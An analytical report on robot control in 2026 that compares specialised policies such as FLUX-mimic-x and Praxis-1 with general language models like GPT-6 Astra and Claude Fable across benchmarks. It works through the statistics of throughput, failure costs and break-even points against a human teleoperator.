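Runway had Praxis-1 running on real robots before its public release. The launch partners were Noble Machines, which makes a legged humanoid for heavy lifting, Standard Bots, which makes a six-jointed industrial arm, and Ultra, which makes a two-armed packing station for warehouses. Runway says a single version of Praxis-1 adapted to different robots with light fine-tuning. Its announcements show the Standard Bots and Ultra robots but give no success rates for them, so they establish only that the model can control those machines.

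Noble Machines' trial is the most informative. The robot had to pick up wooden planks one at a time and put them in a container. After fine-tuning on half an hour of examples, it succeeded in all 15 attempts at the task it had been taught, according to Le Fil Robotique. If the examples averaged 20 seconds, like mimic's, half an hour is about 90 of them, which is very little data for a humanoid. Fifteen successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 80 percent.

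The harder test used a messy pile of planks that the robot had not seen before. The robot cleared the pile in six of ten attempts. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 31 to 83 percent, so Runway and Noble Machines can't yet tell whether the robot succeeds more often than it fails.

Clearing a whole pile is harder than moving one plank, because a single unrecovered mistake makes the attempt fail. If the pile had ten planks and the robot handled each with the same reliability $p$, then $p^{10} = 0.6$ and $p$ is about 95 percent. With five planks, $p$ would be about 90 percent. The robot may therefore have handled individual planks successfully much more often than six times out of ten. A robot that notices a dropped plank and picks it up again can still clear the pile, and Praxis-1 did recover from failed actions in the November comparison with a teleoperator.

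Le Fil Robotique cautions that the pile result comes from a single partner and doesn't include cycle times. A humanoid that clears six out of ten piles in two minutes each could be worth having in a timber yard, with a person standing by to clear the other four. If it takes half an hour per pile, it might make more sense for that person to move all the planks.

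## General language models controlling robots, autumn 2026

The two highest-ranked systems on RoboLab-120 use general language models, the kind people also use for writing and programming. Such a model takes in camera images, reasons in text, and then issues movement commands or writes a program that issues them. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. SayCan's language model could split a job like cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to carry out the steps, which proved harder. The next year, Google trained a language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output gripper positions itself. This model, RT-2, was the first VLA, and its largest version issued only one to three commands per second.

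GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, could position a gripper although it was not a dedicated robot model. An OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the fifth attempt looked very good. The model briefly ranked first on the manipulation benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and did much better, so a score from this autumn is hard to interpret without the model's version number.

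### One control cycle

Suppose the task is to put a red block in a bowl. A program sends the model the latest camera images, the gripper's position and the instruction. The model works out in text that the block is 4 centimetres to the left of the gripper and 10 below it, and replies with a new gripper position. Ordinary software then calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there (inverse kinematics), and the arm moves. The program then takes new images and repeats the cycle.

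A robot controlled by a general language model stands still for most of a run while it waits for the model's replies. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study by the Chinese company SenseTime and partners, reports that a humanoid controlled by GPT-6 Astra spent about 90 percent of each run waiting. The study also reports an average computing time of 55 minutes on RoboDojo, where the standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement per task.

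A faster arm would therefore hardly help. If computing takes up 90 percent of a one-hour task and the model becomes ten times faster, the task takes

$$60 \times \left(0.1 + \frac{0.9}{10}\right) \approx 11\ \text{minutes}.$$

Making fewer decisions also saves time. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes tests on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark easily confused with RoboColosseum, which evaluates real robots. With feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the model averaged 16.7 decisions and 32.5 minutes per task, or nearly two minutes per decision. Without the feedback, it averaged 35.6 decisions and 58 minutes, and succeeded less often.

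### Positions, programs and ready-made moves

Developers can give a language model anything from direct control of a robot's motors to a menu of ready-made skills. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tried several levels of control on robots including a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot.

Direct control of fast movements fails because of the delay. According to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra steer a walking robot at 50 commands per second lasted five seconds. Joint angles also seem to be an awkward format for a language model. In the SenseTime study, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 9.7 percent of RoboDojo tasks when specifying joint angles and 15.6 percent when specifying gripper positions. Letting it choose between one and four positions per reply raised the success rate to 20 percent and cut the number of tokens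 by more than half.

Limiting a language model to predefined moves can be too restrictive. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. The model succeeded 25 percent of the time when it chose from predefined moves using a text description of the scene, and 90 percent of the time on a harder test when it controlled the arms from camera images. A conventional control program succeeded 30 percent of the time on the harder test. Each attempt cost about $5.

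The model can also write a program that handles part of the job without further replies from the model. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes an older system, CaP-Agent0, that works this way. It splits taking a lift into pressing the button, lowering the arm and driving in, and writes code for the button press. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

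### Artificial Analysis' humanoid

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had language models control physical robot arms in its laboratory in a test called AA-Robotics v0.1. A simulated version with a humanoid followed on 25 November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks for a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

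Each model gets five practice attempts at a task and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then makes ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. A full success earns 100 points and partial progress earns fewer.

| Model | Score | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

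GPT-6.2 Astra's lead is probably real, although the ten attempts at a task all rely on the same notes and so aren't fully independent. The difference between the other two could easily be luck.

The models' skills are uneven, which the average doesn't show. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

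### The Robot Intelligence Index

Every benchmark has its own tasks and scoring, so 71 points on one can't be compared with 46 percent on another. The company Playground gets round this by comparing policies only with others on the same benchmark. Its Robot Intelligence Index turns the results into ratings like those of chess players. If policies A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the odds that A outscores B on a benchmark are

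$$\text{odds} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}.$$

On 23 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2051, about 800 points above π0, which preceded π0.5 and was the best policy in the index in October 2024. That gap gives GPT-6.2 Astra odds of about 100 to 1 against π0. Claude Fable 5.2 was second, at about 50 to 1, and both ranked ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) calculates that the leader's odds against π0 doubled every five months for two years and have doubled every five weeks since September.

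Playground calls this a ninefold rise in relative capabilities in three months. That figure is easy to misread because a policy that succeeds 60 percent of the time on every benchmark will nearly always outscore one that succeeds 50 percent of the time, so its odds of outscoring the other could be enormous even though it completes only a fifth more tasks. The change is more tangible on five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, where the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 percent in the year before.

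The five-week doubling also depends heavily on two releases. From September until early November, the odds for successive leading models stayed near 20 to 1. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then added 281 points in eight days, which multiplies the odds by five. Dedicated robot models are still improving at the slower, two-year pace.

Better programming explains only part of the jump. Among 21 language models, those that do better on coding benchmarks usually control robots better, but GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 190 points higher. Playground believes the companies are now training their models specifically for robots. That would fit the ratings, but public results aren't enough to confirm it.

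The index does not measure speed or cost, and language models are still slow and expensive. On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, the top language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks and needs about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens for each one it completes. These figures evidently include failed attempts, because Playground projects that a success rate of nine in ten would reduce them to about 3 minutes and $12 "purely by failing less". A single attempt must therefore take around 3 minutes, so even a model that never failed would complete only about 20 of these tasks an hour. FLUX-mimic-x completed 3.08 tasks a minute, or about 185 an hour, though on different and perhaps easier tasks.

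Playground expects a success rate of nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, and about one in four at the two-year pace. The higher figure is weakly supported because it relies on a trend from only two releases, but those releases make the lower figure look pessimistic.

### Near-perfect in simulation, slow on real robots

The SenseTime study gave GPT-6 Astra, the September model, two advantages in simulation. If a benchmark included demonstrations, the model first studied them and wrote itself a package of notes, reference movements and small programs. It also got up to ten times the usual number of steps.

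With both, GPT-6 Astra's success rate exceeded 95 percent on SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, and on three benchmarks derived from LIBERO. On RoboDojo it reached 81.9 percent, roughly three times its rate with the standard number of steps. The extra steps helped because the model often noticed a failed action and tried something else, the same kind of recovery that mimic and Runway advertise.

Long waits do not lower a score in simulation. An average RoboDojo attempt with the larger allowance took more than three hours. On LIBERO-Long++, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded over 97 percent of the time without extra steps, an attempt still took nearly an hour and about a million tokens, which the team prices at roughly a dollar.

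The team then tried eight real robot setups, without demonstrations and usually with a 60-minute limit. A person wrote instructions about the robot and sometimes about how to grasp things.

| Real task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Pick up and place rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Fold cloth with a Franka arm | 2 of 4 |
| Find things with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Pick up and drop objects with a G1 humanoid | 2 of 3 |
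| Insert a plug, on three different robots | 0 of 11 |

The contrast between the first and last rows is far too large to be due to chance. 虎嗅网 reports a similar contrast from September, when GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Physical Intelligence's policy needed a median of 1.3 seconds to insert an Ethernet plug, but it had been trained on that task.

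Real robots also limit how often a model can retry. Two of three plug attempts on one arm ended in a collision fault. A robot finger stalled during repeated grasping attempts and heated to 62 °C. An overheated torso ended both runs of another task. A single trial with the humanoid took over an hour, and an operator had to stand by throughout with an emergency stop.

While GPT-6 Astra was putting a flower into a vase, the camera on the arm holding the flower didn't show the vase's mouth, so the model moved the free arm until that arm's camera had a clear view. Policies rarely learn to do this from teleoperation, because teleoperators usually watch the scene with their own eyes and have no reason to move a camera during demonstrations.

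To see how the delay matters in a changing scene, the team built a simulated flat in which time keeps running while the model decides. GPT-6 Astra had to fry an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took eight seconds, and the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg had set, so the egg charred.

### Robots' Last Exam

The newer models did no better when they had to do a whole job. Robots' Last Exam, a simulated benchmark released on 28 November, tests models on complete jobs such as making a latte or scanning groceries at a till. The model gets the order but no step-by-step instructions. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports the first results for nine models and 16 jobs.

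In one mode, the model moves two free-floating grippers without having to control arms or joints. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs this way, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other mode, the model has to control a simulated two-armed robot on wheels, and none of the nine models completed any jobs. Each model tried each job only once per mode, so the order of the leaders is uncertain, but bad luck is unlikely to explain why all nine failed every job in the second mode.

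Claude Fable 5.2 took about five hours per job. It used 38 percent of its requests for programming and working with files, for instance to process images to get a clearer view. GPT-6.2 Astra used none for this and sent mostly movement commands.

Small errors add up over a job. If the robot doesn't press the coffee grounds firmly enough, the espresso goes wrong later. When the team tested 80 separate steps, each starting from a correctly prepared scene, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 48.75 percent. If a job has five such steps and they succeed independently, the chance of completing all five is

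$$0.4875^5 \approx 0.03,$$

or about half a job out of 16. It completed two, probably because some jobs are easier than others, but the calculation shows why a decent score on single actions goes with a poor one on whole jobs.

To check whether an unrealistic simulator could explain the failures, the team had GPT-6 Astra write programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag, and ran them both in simulation and on a real robot. The programs succeeded 85.6 percent of the time on the real robot, 8 to 13 percentage points less than in simulation, depending on the task. The simulator is therefore fairly realistic for these three tasks, which are much simpler than a shift in a café. The result is also encouraging for robots that run code a language model wrote beforehand, since these programs called the model only at set stages.

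### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Some researchers expect general models to take over. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that "one large model" could both reason very well and produce very good actions. Recent progress supports this view, as does the ability of general models to attempt new tasks without costly demonstrations. On RoboColiseum, general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space.

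Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will "just take over everything". Shen says it is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too large to run on the robot, which would still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed. The RoboColiseum results also support Shen's view. All four general models tested there did worse than the specialised policy Paimon at work like opening doors and pouring. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score of the four, 76.28 percent against 75.99 for GPT-6 Astra.

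The decision about the egg took eight seconds, about 80 times FLUX-mimic's reaction time of 101 milliseconds. General models would have to halve their delay more than six times to catch up, and they are currently too slow to catch a slipping part. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) concludes only that general models are sufficient for manipulation tasks that consist mainly of deliberate planning.

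The obvious compromise is to let a general model plan and a specialised policy move. In the SenseTime study, how the two worked together made a great difference on RoboDojo:

| Set-up | Success rate | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra sets goals, π0.5 moves unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra checks π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
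| Astra checks π0.5's movements and uses notes from demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Checking every few movements brings back most of the delay that the policy was supposed to avoid. A system that called GPT-6 Astra less often worked well on RoboMME, a benchmark of tasks that require memory, such as finding an object that has gone out of sight. Astra chose the next goal, π0.5 carried it out, and a small third model checked whether it was done. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026), this system succeeded 79 percent of the time, with fewer than four calls to Astra and about 81 seconds per attempt. The results probably differ from those on RoboDojo because π0.5 could already make most of the movements in RoboMME and needed Astra only to choose among them, whereas the movements in RoboDojo were too hard for it.

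Specialised policies are also cheaper for repetitive work. A factory job that a robot repeats 2,000 times a week would cost $10,000 a week in tokens at Toropov's $5 per attempt, while demonstrations are mostly a one-off expense. For a job that comes up twice a year, a general model may be the better choice, even at $5 and half an hour per attempt.

The two kinds of model may also become harder to tell apart. If Playground is right that the companies now train general models for robots, they are doing what Google did with RT-2 on a larger scale. A smaller, faster version of such a model that runs on the robot would be much like a VLA. General models can also help to build specialised ones. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to generate training data and simulated environments. 虎嗅网 describes a researcher who gave Astra recordings of a real robot, which it used to calibrate the cameras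 and rebuild the scene in a simulator. A policy could practise there thousands of times, then run the real arm without a language model in the control loop.

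## The November 2026 tests: results and what they show

Specialised policies are still much faster than general language models. Tests reported in November 2026 compared one such policy, FLUX-mimic-x, with a human teleoperator. The policy successfully completed 3.08 tasks per minute, 68 percent more than the teleoperator's 1.83. But it succeeded in 71.2 percent of its attempts, compared with 94.7 percent for the teleoperator. The tests also included Runway's Praxis-1, which recovered from failed actions.

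### What is missing from the public record

Searches have not found the original report, so these figures come without a description of the test. It is unclear who ran the test, which robot and tasks they chose, how many attempts the policy and the person made, and how long an attempt could last. The operator's experience and equipment are unknown, as are the scores of Praxis-1 and any other models. It is also not confirmed that the policy and the person used the same robot.

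The developers' publications don't fill these gaps. The BMW study gives success rates but no speeds. MoveTheNeedle.news, which covered the study on 19 November, described reliable work "at production speed" as something BMW still had to test. Runway's November release reports results from simulated benchmarks and doesn't mention a teleoperator.

The format resembles PhAIL's. But PhAIL's teleoperator was about three times as fast in spring and never failed, so the November figures can't come from the same bin-picking task with the same human baseline. A later round with harder tasks could produce figures like these, though the resemblance isn't evidence that Positronic ran the tests.

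It is also hard to say whether 71.2 percent is a good result for a mimic model. Air Street Press reports a company figure of 95 percent for a preview version of FLUX-mimic that sorted soft parts into trays without task-specific training. On the same task, an adapted π0.5 reached 55 percent, and a policy that mimic had trained heavily for it reached 70 percent. In the BMW study, FLUX-mimic averaged 82.8 percent on one pair of arms and 60 percent on another, and the November figure falls between those two. The November figure might be lower than 95 percent because FLUX-mimic-x runs faster and makes more mistakes, but harder tasks, a different robot or stricter scoring would explain the difference just as well.

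### Attempts and failures per minute

Throughput and success rate together reveal how many attempts the policy and the person made, provided that two assumptions hold. One is that the testers pooled all attempts before calculating the scores. The other is that the clock ran during every attempt, including the failed ones. Dividing throughput by the success rate then gives the attempts per minute:

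$$\frac{3.08}{0.712} \approx 4.33 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.83}{0.947} \approx 1.93$$

The rest follows from these two numbers:

| | FLUX-mimic-x | Teleoperator |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per minute | 3.08 | 1.83 |
| Attempts per minute | 4.33 | 1.93 |
| Failures per minute | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Average time per attempt | 13.9 s | 31.0 s |
| Average time between failures | 48 s | 9.8 min |
| Failures per 100 successes | 40 | 6 |

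The policy made more than twice as many attempts per minute as the person and failed about five times as often per attempt. It therefore failed about twelve times as often per minute, which is the rate that someone cleaning up after the robot would notice.

FLUX-mimic-x failed about every 48 seconds, which is frequent even compared with the spring, when Arkhangelsky reported about four minutes between human assists for PhAIL's best model. FLUX-mimic-x had a much higher success rate than that model, but it worked so much faster that its failures came closer together. The two intervals don't measure quite the same thing, since some of the November failures may not have needed help.

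The assumption about pooling matters if the test included several tasks. Suppose a policy completes five easy tasks a minute or one hard task a minute, while a person completes two of either kind. Averaging the two rates gives the policy 3 tasks a minute and the person 2. But to do one easy task and one hard one, the policy needs 72 seconds (12 plus 60) and the person needs 60 (30 plus 30). If the November testers averaged the throughput of separate tasks in this way, the table's figures for attempts and failures are only approximate, and a few quick tasks could account for much of the policy's lead.

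### When the person comes out ahead

Throughput includes the time the robot spends on a failed attempt. But if the testers stopped the clock between attempts to put the parts back, as many testers do, it leaves out the time spent recovering from the failure. That time counts in a factory, where someone may have to stop the robot, fetch a part from under the table and restart the robot.

Suppose each failure costs $c$ seconds of extra time, during which the robot does nothing useful. Without this cost, the policy needs 60 / 3.08 = 19.5 seconds per success and the person needs 32.8. The policy has 0.288 / 0.712 = 0.404 failures for every success, and the person has 0.056. The total time per success is then

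$$19.5 + 0.404\,c \quad \text{for the policy,} \qquad 32.8 + 0.056\,c \quad \text{for the person.}$$

The policy starts with a lead of 13.3 seconds per success and loses 0.348 seconds of it for every second that a failure costs. The two are equal when

$$c = \frac{32.8 - 19.5}{0.404 - 0.056} \approx 38\ \text{seconds}.$$

If a failure costs more than about 38 seconds, the person completes more tasks. This is how the net throughput changes with the cost:

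| Extra time per failure | FLUX-mimic-x, successes per minute | Teleoperator, successes per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 1.83 |
| 10 s | 2.55 | 1.80 |
| 20 s | 2.18 | 1.77 |
| 38 s | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 60 s | 1.37 | 1.66 |
| 2 min | 0.88 | 1.52 |

If each failure causes a one-minute delay, the policy loses more than half of its throughput, while the person's throughput hardly changes because the person rarely fails.

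Whether 38 seconds is a lot depends on the workplace. Someone standing next to the robot can put a dropped foam cover back in the bin in five seconds. A worker who must come from another station, wait for the arm to stop safely and restart the program will probably take longer than 38 seconds. The policy would therefore look better in a laboratory with an attentive supervisor than on a factory floor where one person looks after a row of machines.

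### Counting the human's time instead of the robot's

The break-even point changes if the robot can leave a dropped part where it is and carry on with the next one instead of waiting. The robot then still achieves 3.08 successes per minute, and a failure takes up only the time of the person who picks up the part. At 10 seconds per failure, that is about 12.5 seconds of work per minute, or a fifth of one person's time. One person could perhaps look after four such robots, which together would complete about 12 tasks a minute.

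A teleoperator is always occupied with a single robot, so teleoperation requires about 33 seconds of human work per success. The policy requires about 4 seconds if each failure takes 10 seconds to put right. It requires less work per success than teleoperation until a failure takes about 94 seconds to put right, at which point one robot's failures would keep almost two people busy.

The policy's advantage over a teleoperator is larger and more robust in labour than in speed. The labour advantage is less relevant to a car factory, though, because a factory is unlikely to employ people to pack foam covers by remote control. Teleoperation makes more sense in places people can't go, such as inside a nuclear plant, but failures there may be hard to fix.

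MoveTheNeedle.news points out that operators spend time both teaching the robot and helping it later. At a failure rate like November's, the help soon takes more time than the teaching. FLUX-mimic learned to line up strut covers fairly well from two hours of demonstrations. If a robot failed 1.25 times a minute and each failure took 10 seconds of someone's time, the help would add up to two hours after about nine and a half hours of operation. From the second day on, a factory would gain more from a policy that fails less than from one that learns faster, even if the more reliable policy needed many more hours of demonstrations.

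### If the clock counted only successes

Testers might also arrive at a figure like 3.08 by timing only the successful attempts, because a failed attempt has no obvious finishing time, and then converting the average into tasks per minute. In that case, 3.08 per minute means that an average success took 19.5 seconds, and failures haven't lowered the figure.

If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the true throughput is then

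$$3.08 \times 0.712 \approx 2.19 \qquad\qquad 1.83 \times 0.947 \approx 1.73$$

successes per minute. The policy's lead shrinks from 68 to 27 percent, and the extra cost at which the person draws level falls from 38 to about 21 seconds per failure.

Failed attempts may also last longer than successful ones, for example if a robot keeps prodding at a fixture until its time runs out. On this reading of the clock, the duration of a failed attempt replaces $c$ in the equation above, so the person has the higher throughput if the average failure lasts more than 38 seconds. Failures could easily last that long. The person's successes took almost 33 seconds on average, and some must have taken longer, so any time limit was probably well above 38 seconds. The person was more productive if most of the policy's failures were timeouts, but the policy was more productive if most were parts it dropped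 early.

This reading would also help explain the policy's speed. The teleoperation recordings that mimic collected for the BMW study last 19.7 seconds on average, almost exactly as long as a success by FLUX-mimic-x would have taken. If the tasks were similar, the policy worked at the pace of mimic's demonstrators, as a policy trained by imitation should, and the operator in the test was slower than they were. The match may well be a coincidence, since the November tasks could have been quite different.

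If the clock covered every attempt, attempts by FLUX-mimic-x averaged 13.9 seconds. For similar tasks, that would mean either that the policy moved faster than its demonstrators or that many of its failures ended early and lowered the average.

With published recordings of every run, like PhAIL's, anyone could check which clock the testers used.

### What Praxis-1's recovery adds

The only public observation of Praxis-1 in the tests is that it recovered from failed actions. It isn't clear what failed or what the robot did next. The robot may have closed its gripper on nothing and reached for the object again, which many policies can do. Noticing that a part was slightly crooked in its fixture, taking it out and putting it back in properly would be more impressive, because the difference between crooked and straight may be only a few pixels in the camera image.

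The number of recoveries is also unknown. A robot described as recovering from failed actions may recover from one failure in twenty or nineteen in twenty, and it could work for long without help only at the higher rate. Runway has published the model with built-in support for LeRobot, Hugging Face's toolkit for robot learning, so other laboratories can count the recoveries themselves.

To see what recovery could be worth, take an invented case with the numbers of FLUX-mimic-x. Suppose that 71.2 percent is the success rate of a single try. After half of the failed tries, the part is still within reach, so the robot tries again with the same chance of success, as often as necessary. After the other half, the part is gone. The chance $P$ of eventually completing the task is

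$$P = 0.712 + 0.288 \times 0.5 \times P,$$

which gives $P = 0.712 / 0.856$, or about 83 percent. With only one retry allowed, it would be 81.5 percent, so most of the gain comes from the first retry.

It would be natural to expect higher throughput too. But if every try takes 13.9 seconds, the throughput stays exactly the same:

| | No retries | Retries after half of the failed tries |
|---|---|---|
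| Tasks started per minute | 4.33 | 3.70 |
| Success rate per task | 71.2% | 83.2% |
| Successes per minute | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Failures left for a person, per minute | 1.25 | 0.62 |

A retry takes the place of a first try at the next task and has the same chance of success, so retrying does not increase the robot's successes per minute. It does halve the number of failures left for someone else to deal with. The person then draws level with the robot when each remaining failure takes about 91 extra seconds to deal with, up from 38. If the person can also correct half of their own failures, the figure is 76 seconds.

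Recovery also makes the robot faster if it detects the failure quickly. If it detects after four seconds that its hand is empty and starts again at once, it saves the remaining ten seconds of the attempt, and throughput rises to 3.43 successes per minute. If it fumbles with the same part for 30 seconds before it tries properly again, throughput falls to 2.64. In that case, a robot scored only on throughput would do better to abandon the part and take the next one, but a factory might prefer the slow recovery because nobody has to come and help.

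FLUX-mimic-x's 71.2 percent success rate may already include the benefit of retries. If the November testers let the robot keep trying within an attempt, as in the BMW study, the successes include attempts in which it missed a grasp and corrected it, and the remaining 28.8 percent are failures it couldn't recover from. Retries could then add much less than in the invented case.

### Dropped parts, damaged parts and spoiled kits

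The analysis so far counts only the time lost to a failure. That is reasonable when a foam cover falls back into the bin, since the robot will pick it up again later, but not when a control unit falls on the floor, since the factory may have to test it or throw it away even if it looks fine.

Damage can outweigh speed even when it is rare. Suppose a factory gains 10 cents from each part placed, a part costs €100, and one failure in 200 ruins the part. Each failure then costs 50 cents on average. Every minute, the policy earns 31 cents from its successes but destroys 62 cents' worth of parts, so the factory loses 31 cents a minute by running it. The teleoperated robot earns 18 cents a minute and destroys 5 cents' worth of parts.

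In this example, the policy is ahead only if the average failure costs less than 11 cents, which is slightly more than a success is worth. If each part costs €100, the policy could ruin a part in at most about one of every 900 failures and stay ahead. With foam covers that cost 10 cents each, it could ruin every cover it fails to place and still be slightly ahead.

Many factory jobs also consist of several steps, and the policy's lower success rate compounds with each step. If a five-part kit has to be restarted whenever a part is misplaced, the policy would complete 18 percent of the kits it starts (0.712 to the fifth power), and the person would complete 76 percent. Even if both abandon a kit at the first mistake and lose no time starting another, the person would finish about 0.33 kits per minute and the policy 0.28. If a misplaced part can simply be placed again, the policy is faster,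 at 0.62 kits per minute against the person's 0.37.

With the same two success rates, the policy is therefore the better choice in one factory and the person in another, depending on what a mistake does to the work already finished. A test with separate short tasks doesn't measure that effect.

### Could it be luck?

The number of attempts is unknown, but if 71.2 percent is a share of pooled attempts, there must have been at least 52, because no smaller number gives a percentage that rounds to 71.2 (37 successes in 52 attempts is 71.15 percent). For the person's 94.7 percent, 18 successes in 19 attempts would be enough.

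At these minimum numbers, the policy would have worked for 12 minutes and the person for less than 10. In a test that small, a gap as large as the one reported would occur about one time in twenty even if the two were equally reliable, so the person's better reliability would be likely but not certain. With 100 attempts each, it would be beyond reasonable doubt, because the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 62 to 79 percent for the policy and 88 to 98 percent for the person.

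Arkhangelskiy's warning about small tests applies mainly to close results, so fewer attempts than usual are needed to establish the ranking here. If the length of individual attempts typically varied by about half the average, luck is unlikely to explain the policy's whole lead in throughput, even in the minimum test. But the true lead could then be anything from about 20 to 135 percent.

The break-even point is even less certain because it depends on the failure rate. With 100 attempts, the policy's true success rate could be as low as 62 percent, which would put the break-even point at about 18 seconds lost per failure instead of 38. At a success rate of 79 percent, it would be about 74 seconds. A manager who knows that each failure loses 40 seconds couldn't tell from a test of that size whether the policy or the teleoperator would get more done.

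More detailed scoring would help more than a few extra attempts. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) found that testers can tell competing policies apart sooner when they score how far each attempt got than when they record only success or failure. Such scores would also give some indication of how serious a failure was. A robot that misses its grasp usually leaves the part in the bin, while one that fails during the last centimetre of an insertion may jam it in the fixture.

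### One operator on one day

If only one operator took part, the tests can't show how the policy compares with other operators, however many tasks that person completed.

To match the policy, the operator would have had to cut the time per success by about 40 percent, from 32.8 to 19.5 seconds. Equipment made a larger difference in the tomato task, where operators took half as long with a motion-capture suit as with a headset. If the November operator used a headset, a better interface might have made the operator faster than the policy.

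The operator's speed also depends on the instructions given. An operator who succeeds 94.7 percent of the time is probably working carefully, and may not have known that the testers would compare successes per minute. If hurrying had lowered the success rate to 80 percent, the operator would have had to finish each attempt in 15.6 seconds, half the actual time, to match the policy's throughput. Less caution alone probably couldn't have closed the gap, but less caution and a faster interface together might have.

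A longer test could also have helped the policy, because teleoperation strains the eyes and attention, and people slow down as they tire. The policy doesn't tire, although its grippers wear, its cameras shift, and the parts in the bin may start to look different from those in the demonstrations. A ten-minute test would not have measured the operator's fatigue or the effect of these changes on the policy.

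### In what sense the model beat the human

The policy beat this operator at completing these tasks when the timing covered every attempt, and the margin is hard to attribute to luck. This is a real change from the spring, when the best policy in PhAIL had about 19 percent of a teleoperator's throughput. The comparison is rough because the tasks were almost certainly different, and some of the apparent progress may be due to which models took part.

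The policy failed about five times as often per attempt as the human operator, so the result doesn't show that it is better in general. Its lead disappears if a failure loses more than 38 seconds of the robot's time, or more than about 1.1 times the value of a success. Failures in many car factory jobs would exceed these thresholds, but failures in sorting cheap, sturdy parts over a bin that catches whatever the robot drops would not.

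In PhAIL, a person working with their own hands was about four times as fast as the teleoperator. If the same ratio applied to the November tests, a person working by hand would complete more than seven tasks a minute, over twice as many as FLUX-mimic-x.
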